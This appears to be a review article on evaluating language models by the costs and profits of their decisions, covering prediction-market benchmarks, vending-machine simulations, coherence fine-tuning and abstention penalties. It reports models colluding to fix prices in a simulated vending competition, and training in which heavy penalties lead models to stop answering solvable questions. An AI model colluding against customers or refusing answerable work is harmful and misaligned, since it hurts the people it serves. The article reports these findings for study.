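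Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, derive a general formula for this. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p, the price is q, and the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets against the event if that number is negative. For a yes-or-no contract,

expected profit = (Brier score of the price − Brier score of the forecast) + (p − q)² − price impact.

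Price impact is the extra cost when a purchase pushes the price up. Under this rule B buys a fifth of each contract. Over all 100 contracts, the first term is −0.8 and the second is 1.0. Without price impact, B therefore expects to make 20 cents, a fifth of what it makes by buying whole contracts. Because the second term is never negative, a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit if the truth tends to lie on its side of the price.

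### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that scores language models by both accuracy and simulated profit. Each day it takes 20 open events from Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events. An event such as the next basketball championship contains a separate yes-or-no market for each team. GPT-4o searches the web for news, and every model gets the same news and current market prices, so differences in search skill don't affect the results. The models then give a probability for each market and update it as the event approaches.

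The paper covers 72,136 markets across 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sports. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the last three hours before an outcome, when prices reflect breaking news faster than the models' forecasts do.

To calculate returns, they simulate a bet of $1 in every market. If Yes costs q_Y and No costs q_N, the rule is to buy Yes when

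p/q_Y ≥ (1 − p)/q_N,

and No otherwise. The dollar therefore goes to the side with the higher expected payout according to the model's own forecast. At 25 cents, it buys four contracts and returns either $4 or nothing. The average return is the amount that comes back per dollar, so 1 means breaking even.

| Model | Brier score | Rank of 23 | Average return (95% interval) | Rank of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
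| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 6 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 4 | 0.959 ± 0.109 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 5 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 9 | 0.982 ± 0.093 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 15 | 0.970 ± 0.104 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 19 | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 23 | 0.884 ± 0.058 | 13 |

None of the 23 models broke even. The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.15 across all of them, but 0.70 across the five that the paper features in its main text.

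Much of the disagreement between the two rankings could be noise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.1's average return runs from 0.89 to 1.08, which includes the average returns of the next eleven models. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout have clearly different returns, but the Brier score ranks those two in the same order. So the paper shows that a return ranking can look very different from an accuracy ranking, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would really earn more than GPT-5.

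The betting rule also makes a model bet when its forecast gives no reason to buy either side, whereas a real trader who agreed with the price would keep the dollar. Yang and colleagues include a forecaster that repeats the price, like A, and its average return is 0.90. The two sides tie for such a forecaster, and the paper is inconsistent about ties: the main text resolves them as Yes and the appendix as No. The 0.90 therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

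Rankings on the live leaderboard have changed too. eWeek's *Can AI Predict the Future?* listed GPT-5 first for accuracy and o3-mini first for returns, but in the paper o3-mini is 11th on both measures. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* gives a later ranking, with the company's own model, Foresight V3, first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. That ranking is a single overall order, so it doesn't show whether models still rank differently on accuracy and returns.

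Gu and colleagues, some of whom also built Prophet Arena, report separate results for newer models, based on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. They made each stake proportional to the gap between the model's forecast and the market price. Most models still lost money, but several of the best did not.

| Model | Brier improvement on the market | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.0076 | +38.9% |
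| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −0.0056 | +7.3% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −0.0059 | +16.8% |

The two rankings now agree except at the bottom, although the models did not all forecast the same events. With prompt B, GPT-5.5 resembles forecaster B. Its inaccuracy cost it 15.4% of the money staked, but the distance between its forecasts and the price earned it 32.2%.

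Models have also become much better forecasters since the first Prophet Arena results. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best forecasting bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

### Luck, price impact and the size of the bet

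Returns are noisy partly because cheap contracts pay many times their price when they win. University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a football match in which Toronto FC's chance of winning was 11% according to the market and 30% according to o3-mini. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake. Over 100 bets of $1, one such win adds 0.09 to the average return, more than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in the paper.

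At a fair price q, the variance of the return on a $1 bet is (1 − q)/q. The variance is 1 for a contract at 50 cents and about 8 for one at 11 cents, so a tester needs about eight times as many bets at 11 cents to measure the average return with the same precision. The edge to detect is also small. The 2026 paper *Foresight Arena* puts it at 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score for an agent competing with a busy market.

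A few bets can also dominate the results of real trading. Gu and colleagues let Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. It ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays past markets, a simple trading rule made most of its profit in one volatile Bitcoin episode.

Simulated bets also assume that a trader can buy any amount at the quoted price. Suppose forecaster B's purchases steadily push each price from 50 to 60 cents, so that B pays 55 cents on average. If B buys a fifth of each contract, the higher price turns its expected profit of 20 cents into a loss of 80 cents. Some markets are run by an automated dealer that sets prices by a proper scoring rule. Gu and colleagues prove that if a trader on such a market moves the price all the way to its own forecast,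 the price impact always cancels the (p − q)² term. Profit then equals the accuracy gap, so a less accurate forecaster can't expect to make money. Kalshi instead matches buyers with sellers, so the price impact depends on how many contracts people are offering at each price.

Results with real money have varied widely. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade from January 12 to March 9, 2026. On Kalshi, all six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, a rival exchange where they started trading on February 9, they lost 1.1% on average. The models could search all of Polymarket for bets but were limited to a fixed list of 29 series on Kalshi. This difference and the shorter trading period on Polymarket may partly explain the smaller losses there.

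In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a startup founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the claim. But founders whose AI lost money have less reason to mention it, so such stories are poor evidence of what a typical forecasting system would earn.

Apart from luck, returns depend on the betting rule as well as the forecasts. When Gu and colleagues applied their staking rule to Claude Fable 5's forecasts, the return was 48 percentage points higher than when they bet only on the largest disagreement in each event. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also keeps the forecaster fixed and finds, on a modest sample, that rules for choosing, sizing and limiting bets materially change the outcome. A buyer who wants a complete trading system therefore has a reason to score the whole system by its profit, while one who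 wants probabilities to use elsewhere has a reason to look at the Brier score as well.

### Running a vending machine

Money can also be used to score a long series of decisions that involve no stated probabilities. In Vending-Bench, made by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

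The same model can do well in one run and fail badly in another. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed its orders well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. It then sent emails objecting when the daily fees continued. An average over five runs can hide a failure like this, which would matter a lot to an owner with one shop.

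Andon Labs also had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is far below $63,000, but a machine with two competitors would be expected to earn less than one with none.

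There is little evidence on whether these balances follow accuracy benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 was among the most accurate models on AA-Omniscience's factual questions, yet it underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to a one-line summary in Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five model agents on a network of machines where every restocking visit costs money. Four of them did worse than a fixed inventory rule, the equivalent here of blocking every payment at the bank.

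Simulated customers may also be easier to deal with than real ones. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time.

### Profit and harm to others

A model can earn a high return without benefiting anyone else. Its winnings come from other traders. Its trades may make the price more accurate, which helps people who rely on that price, but a bot that receives a football score a minute before everyone else can profit while giving the public only information it would soon have had anyway.

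In the vending competition, the models discussed prices by email and began to coordinate them. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. If such an agreement holds, the sellers' balances rise because customers pay more, and the benchmark counts the extra money as better performance. To also score the harm, a tester would have to estimate the customers' losses and decide how much they should count against the profit.

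## Whether models act on the costs they are given

Stating the costs of errors in a prompt is useful only if the model's decisions change accordingly, and in Liu and colleagues' diabetes test they mostly didn't. Suppose a university asks a model whether to offer extra support to a student who has a 15% chance of dropping out. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile when the risk is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. If the model advises against support, there are three possible explanations, which have the same cost to the university but need different remedies. The model may have put the risk at 5% from the start. It may have put the risk at 15% when asked about it alone, then at 5% once the prompt mentioned costs. Or it may have put the risk at 15% both times and advised against support anyway.

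### Beliefs that shift and actions that don't follow

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues measure the last two of these failures separately. They took ten records from each of 20 public datasets, in areas such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure, and turned them into short descriptions. For each of the 200 cases, they asked a model five times how likely an event was, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers to get its reference belief. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same description with a decision to make, and it responded with a probability and an action together.

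The cost ratio was 10:1, 5:1, 1:1, 1:5 or 1:10, which put the threshold at 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% or 90.9%. Each ratio appeared in eight framings, including an insurance policy, a bet, a choice of fees and a plain statement of how much worse one error was than the other. With two repetitions, there were 16,000 prompts for each way of asking.

In one case, a model must decide whether to offer support to a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and passed none of nine courses in two semesters. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. The same decision can be framed as whether to risk 100 on a bet that wins 1,000 if the student drops out, or as a choice between receiving a flat fee of 100 and receiving 1,100 only if the student drops out. The model should offer support, take the bet or choose the larger fee if it puts the probability of dropout above 9.1%, a threshold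 the prompt never includes.

Belief distortion error is the average absolute difference between the reference belief and the probability given with the decision. Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a steady model would score above zero. Yamin and colleagues therefore estimate how large the error would be by chance and report

excess distortion = √(error² − chance error²).

If the error is 0.13 and chance accounts for 0.05, the excess is 0.12.

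Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability the model gives in the same response. Suppose the costs justify support at a probability of 15% but not at 5%. A model that keeps its estimate at 15% and withholds support makes a decision error, with no belief distortion. If it first lowers its estimate to 5%, withholding support is consistent with that estimate, so there is no decision error but a belief distortion of 0.10.

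The second measure has the same weakness as accuracy because it counts contradictions without weighing them. A decision that contradicts the model's own probability p raises the expected cost, calculated from p, by (C_FP + C_FN) × |p − p*|. Withholding support from a student adds 10 to the expected cost if the stated risk is 10% and 560 if it is 60%, but the measure counts each as one contradiction.

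### Fine-tuning for coherence

Yamin and colleagues tested three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, small models that an organisation might run on its own computers to keep data private. They fine-tuned each model on examples that paired a decision prompt with the model's own reference belief and the action that follows from it. In one version the model only answered, and in the other it first reasoned through the expected values. The ranges below are across models.

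| Measure | Models and answer style | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that contradict the stated belief | All six, answer only | 25–50% | Lower for every model, but 16–43% on unfamiliar types of framing |
| Decisions that contradict the stated belief | Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and 9B, with reasoning | 5–8% | Under 2% on familiar framings |
| Decisions that contradict the stated belief | The three smaller models, with reasoning | 15–50% | Several times lower |
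| Excess belief distortion | All six, answer only | 0.16–0.24 | 0.02–0.12 |

The worst of the original models did about as badly as a coin toss, which would contradict a model's belief half the time.

The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new framings. Five datasets, including ones on wildfires and heart disease, appeared only in the test. For answer-only models, the decision error on these was at most 3 percentage points higher than on familiar subjects. When training left out a whole type of framing, such as both kinds of bet, every answer-only model made more errors on that type. With reasoning, Gemma E4B and the two larger Qwen models did worse on unfamiliar types than they had before fine-tuning.

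Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. For answer-only models, new framings raised the distortion by at most 0.02, but new subjects doubled or tripled it. Anyone who fine-tunes a model this way should therefore test it on their own cases and with the wording their users are likely to use.

### When a cost is missing

In a second task, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with irrelevant sentences of similar length. In the student's case, a sentence saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes replaced the cost of needless support. Without that cost there is no threshold, so the right response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

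Before fine-tuning, models that answered without reasoning were right about what, if anything, was missing from only 11% to 43% of prompts. Always replying that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. But on prompts that included both costs, the fine-tuned models still contradicted their own beliefs 12% to 27% of the time.

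Yamin and colleagues therefore split the work between two fine-tuned copies of each model. One copy checks whether the prompt gives both costs. If it doesn't, the copy names what is missing and stops. Otherwise, it passes the prompt to the other copy, which was trained to reason through decisions where both costs are given. A response counted as correct only if the diagnosis and any decision that followed were both correct. The pair scored 88% to 99% for five of the six models, while single answer-only models scored 78% to 94%.

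The task is easier than spotting a missing cost in ordinary use, because the prompt lists what could be missing and asks the model to choose one. The model also doesn't always need to decline to decide when a cost is missing. If the student's risk is 60% and a missed dropout costs 1,000, support is the better choice unless needless support costs more than 1,500. Giving the university this figure would be more helpful than only naming the missing cost.

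### The costs implied by a model's choices

A model that is given no costs still trades one kind of error against the other when it makes decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that trade-off from the model's choices and the probabilities it assigns. The probabilities are needed because a model that diagnoses a disease in nearly everyone may be treating misses as very costly or may be giving nearly everyone a high probability of having the disease. If a model diagnoses the disease in about half of the patients to whom it gives a 25% chance, and more often when the chance is higher, its choices imply that a miss is three times as costly as a false alarm (75/25).

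In one test, a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. Because choices are never perfectly consistent, the method assumes that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost). It then estimates the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral as those that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between these costs are meaningful.

The four diagnostic problems were heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The table shows how often a model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given its stated probability and different sets of costs. The last two columns use costs fitted to new choices made after the prompt supplied extra information.

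| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted, prompt gives the model's own probability | Fitted, prompt gives costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |

On the diabetes cases, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the costs it reported matched none. The fitted costs have an advantage because they come from the same choices they are used to explain, but the gap is large. All four models tended to report a higher ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs than their choices implied. A close match between fitted costs and decisions doesn't prove that a model makes a sensible trade-off. Some models deferred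 almost every case when the prompt gave neither costs nor probabilities, and a very low cost of deferral fits that behaviour perfectly.

When the prompt told the models which costs to use, their implied cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning most often fell short, Llama most often overshot, and DeepSeek-R1 most often moved in the wrong direction. Stating costs also changed the models' probabilities, which typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11 between repeats of the same question and by 0.11 to 0.22 when the prompt added costs.

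Giving a model better information can also change its trade-offs. When Yamin and colleagues put the true probability in the prompt, the models deferred less, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring. The actual reductions in cost therefore bore little relation to those predicted from better information alone (correlation −0.26). When the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new choices, the correlation was 0.75.

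Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar dependence on presentation when twelve models chose between investments. Every model was risk-averse, but reordering the options or adding a plainly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. An implied cost ratio therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and a hospital should estimate the ratio using the prompt it will deploy. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched those levels.

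### Giving a model the probability as well

A tester can isolate the last step by supplying the probability, so the model only has to compare it with a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) did this with 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt gave an answer, the probability that it was correct and a confidence threshold for answering, and the model had to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. A model that followed the threshold with some randomness would also score below 1, but 0.037 indicates almost no response to the threshold.

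Moon then tested ordinary questions with open rubrics, which state the scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. A tester who saw only the 91% might mistake the models' response to the format for caution about the stakes.

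The evidence on larger models is mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that abstention hardly changed. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, though not often enough. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models it examined. But a model can respond to its confidence and still use the wrong threshold. For example, Moon cites a finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%.

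### Agents that take many steps

When an agent makes a series of choices, a wrong move may come from misjudging where it is or from acting against what it has correctly registered. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a 9-by-9 grid, picking up a key to open a door on the way. They recorded 3,194 steps over 200 attempts.

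They estimated the agent's belief about its situation from its activations, and the value it placed on each position from the moves it made. The belief–action gap is the value of the best move under that belief minus the value of the move the agent made. For example, suppose an agent believes there is a 70% chance it is in a square where going up is worth 1 and going right is worth nothing, and a 30% chance it is in one where those values are reversed. The expected value is 0.7 for going up and 0.3 for going right, so if the agent goes right, the gap is 0.4. If it knew which square it was in, it could always choose the move worth 1, which is 0.3 more than it can expect from going up.

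| Average per step | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After the agent reasoned, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. In three illustrative cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into the wall. Its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but seldom because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. Only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether its reports about its current state were correct.

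The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the estimated values. On test data, these values predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so part of the fall may come from measuring with different values. The study covers one model in one simple world, and it measures the shortfall in inferred values, whereas a company would want to measure it in money.

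### A coherent model can still be wrong

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives every student a 60% chance of dropping out and recommends support for all of them. If unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model has no belief distortion and no decision error. But if only 5% of students drop out, supporting everyone costs an average of 95 per student, compared with 50 for supporting no one. A model that ignored its own estimates might do better. In Sharma and colleagues' ticket test, one model's errors did cost more once it followed its own probabilities.

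Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their coherence measures can't detect this problem. The training targets are the model's own beliefs, and the measures never compare a decision with what happened. But a coherent model's decisions follow dependably from its probabilities, so correcting those probabilities should improve the decisions, and a user can change the costs without retraining the model.

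For a simple decision with known costs, ordinary software can provide the same link by prompting the model for a probability before mentioning any costs, comparing the answer with the threshold and choosing the action. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. Their prompts mentioned the penalty, but the researchers applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because they were overconfident. Fine-tuning for coherence is more useful when the costs are described in free text, or when an agent makes too many kinds of decision for anyone to program a rule for each.

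### Training predictors on the cost of decisions

Fine-tuning for coherence trains a model to act on its beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves. Decision-focused learning instead changes the model's predictions to produce less costly decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) defines the loss as the actual cost of the decision a prediction leads to, minus the lowest cost possible with hindsight.

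Suppose a driver can choose between a route that will take 30 minutes and one that will take 32. One predictor estimates 40 and 45 minutes for these routes, and another estimates 32 and 31. The second is far more accurate, with a total squared error of 5 against 269, but following it puts the driver on the slower route, a decision loss of 2 minutes. Following the first puts the driver on the faster route, so its decision loss is zero. *3D-Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary training is the special case in which the cost of a decision is the prediction error itself.

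The decision loss is hard to train on because a small change in a prediction usually doesn't change the decision, so the standard methods have no direction in which to adjust the predictor. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) instead makes small random changes to the predictor's parameters, measures the costs of the resulting decisions, and favours the directions that lead to lower costs. This method needs only the costs of decisions that were tried, whereas many earlier ones also needed the best decision for each training case.

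Training a predictor for one decision can make it worse for others. The estimates of 40 and 45 minutes lead to the right route but would mislead a customer waiting for a parcel. Such training can't improve a predictor whose probabilities are exact, because they are enough to find the decision with the lowest expected cost, whatever the costs are. This may be one reason Kang and Mussmann had mixed results from weighting training examples by cost.

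### Error penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earn higher rewards. The usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) subtract a penalty for wrong answers and give 0 only for declining. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B at each of several penalties and tested the copies on hard problems from the MATH set. The figures for three of these copies are below, some calculated from the published rates.

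| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The copy trained without a penalty is the most accurate. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 gives about 1 fewer right answer per hundred questions but 5 fewer wrong ones, so it is better once a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 is the best of the three only when the penalty applied in use is above about 7. The training penalty therefore does not reliably predict the penalties at which a model is best, and a buyer should calculate the break-even points from test results.

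Other researchers vary the reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents, for which declining takes much less work than a multi-step search. It gives a larger reward for declining questions that the agent can seldom answer, but reduces that reward to discourage the agent from declining just to avoid searching. The base reward depends on how hard a question is for the agent, not on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

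A heavy penalty can also make a model stop answering altogether, as happened when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, on easy questions as well as hard ones. As answers become rare, so do the rewards that could reverse the trend. Training usually includes a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull fades at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the model appears to be improving. In one of their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

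### One model for many penalties

Training a copy for every penalty takes a lot of compute, but early attempts to train one model that adapts to the penalty in its prompt had little success. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the trouble to a standard step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses are wrong answers, which receive the penalty, and four are refusals, which receive 0. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers get −1 and the refusals get +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the division again gives −1 and +1, and the training signal is the same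 for both penalties.

He and colleagues leave out the division, so the largest penalties dominate training. A confidence target of p corresponds to a penalty of p/(1 − p), which is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at 99%. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a given target by (1 − p)^b, and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, so the threshold stays at p.

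This produced a single model that responds to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters increased the share of questions it declined from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. On the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, both this model and one with 30 billion parameters scored below zero on average, so never answering would have scored higher.

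Che and colleagues recommend keeping the decision out of training. They train a model to answer every question and report its confidence, using the Brier score to reward accurate confidence, and apply the threshold only when the model is in use. Elkan gave much the same advice for classifiers. Neither approach always does better in direct comparisons. A study by He and colleagues compared their method with an existing one that trains models to report confidence. It averaged a score over ten values of a target p, where a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. The confidence method scored higher with the smaller model (0.173 to 0.153), and the method from He and colleagues scored higher with the larger one (0.188 to 0.146).

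If a model's answers and confidence are fixed, raising an external threshold never makes it answer more questions, but its confidence may still be wrong. Moon recalibrated small models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set. This worked less well than telling the models that they could reply "I abstain", so a company that relies on such a threshold needs to calibrate the model's confidence on questions like those its users ask.

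## Evaluating models when the costs are unknown or disputed

Whoever builds a public benchmark can't know what an error will cost everyone who later uses the results. One hospital may consider a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and another only 5 times. Accuracy assumes a ratio of 1:1, which few users would choose, though people often cite unknown costs as a reason to report it. A tester would do better to state one set of costs and show how much the conclusion depends on it, average over a plausible range, weight the possible costs by how likely they are, or look for forecasts that serve every user reasonably well.

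### Stating the costs and varying them

For a yes-or-no decision, a user may need only a break-even ratio. The bank can choose model B over model A without knowing exactly what a missed fraud costs, as long as it costs more than three times as much as a wrongly blocked payment. With more kinds of error, there are more costs to vary, and it is easy to vary the wrong one.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested language models as fact-checkers. The models read a claim and the evidence about it, then answered that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. The title refers to the error of answering "supports" or "refutes" when the evidence points both ways. Of 285 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, 150 had conflicting evidence, and a panel of three models deciding by majority vote made this error on 28 of those 150.

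Xu compared the panel with several methods that are more cautious. One withholds a one-sided verdict if the panel's average confidence is below 90%. Another is a two-step check. It first changes a one-sided verdict to "conflicting" if one of the three models, given a separate prompt, finds mixed evidence on an important part of the claim. It then applies the same confidence cutoff. Xu scored the methods with three sets of points. The table uses the mildest set, with counts calculated from the published rates and scores.

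| Outcome | Points each | Plain panel | Confidence cutoff | Two-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right one-sided verdict | +1 | 78 | 65 | 56 |
| Right "conflicting" verdict | +1 | 116 | 116 | 129 |
| One-sided verdict on conflicting evidence | −5 | 28 | 16 | 9 |
| Other wrong one-sided verdict | −3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong "conflicting" verdict | −2 | 22 | 22 | 38 |
| "Insufficient" or verdict withheld | −1 | 34 | 65 | 52 |
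| Total points | | −45 | −11 | +9 |

The two-step check also wins with the two harsher sets. Xu warns that its advantage on this dataset disappears if the two kinds of wrong one-sided verdict carry the same penalty, because the plain panel then becomes competitive. But the counts show that equal penalties aren't enough, since at 3 points each the two-step check still beats the plain panel by 27 points to 11. The plain panel beats every other method Xu scored only if the penalty for each error is below about 1.8 points, which is less than the penalty for a wrong "conflicting" verdict.

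That last penalty matters more. If it rises from 2 points to 4 and nothing else changes, the confidence cutoff alone scores better than the two-step check, at −55 points against −67. A sensitivity analysis should therefore vary every penalty, including those nobody disputes.

Oddly, the published scores match the counts only if a correct answer of "insufficient" loses a point, as a withheld verdict does. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the cautious methods don't change those answers.

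### Averaging over a plausible range

Suppose the bank knows only that a missed fraud costs between 20 and 100 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment. If the two costs are scaled to add up to 1, the cost of a wrongly blocked payment, c, is between about 0.01 and 0.048, and so is the optimal threshold. Most of the ordinary Brier score comes from thresholds outside that range.

Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages only from a lower limit a to an upper limit b. It replaces any forecast below a with a and any forecast above b with b, since such changes don't affect a decision at any threshold in the range. If y is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a good payment, and s is the forecast, then

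bounded Brier score = [average of (y − clipped s)² − average of (y − clipped y)²] / (b − a).

The second average is the squared error that would remain after clipping even if the forecasts were perfect. Like the ordinary Brier score, the result is twice the average cost. Over the bank's range, the result is 0.014 for model B and 0.042 for model D, so B's errors cost about a third as much, although D has the better ordinary Brier score. Flores and colleagues also derive a bounded log loss, which gives equal weight to equal steps in the log-odds of c.

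Their main example concerns tamoxifen, a drug that reduces the risk of breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it. An older standard is 1.66%, many papers use 2%, and a US government task force recommends 3%. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios from 59:1 to 32:1. The researchers compared two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained one of the XGBoost versions with an internal threshold of 2%. The last row is calculated from their formula.

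| Model | AUC | Brier score | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost with 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |
| Give every woman the drug | 0.5 | | about 0.00061 |

The modified XGBoost has by far the worst ordinary Brier score and the best bounded one. (The published bounded scores appear to omit the division by b − a, which doesn't affect the ranking.) But giving every woman the drug would also have beaten the other three models, and the modified version improves on that policy by only about a tenth. The other three have the same bounded score despite their different AUCs, which suggests they make nearly the same decisions at these thresholds. Recalibrating them might have closed much of the gap.

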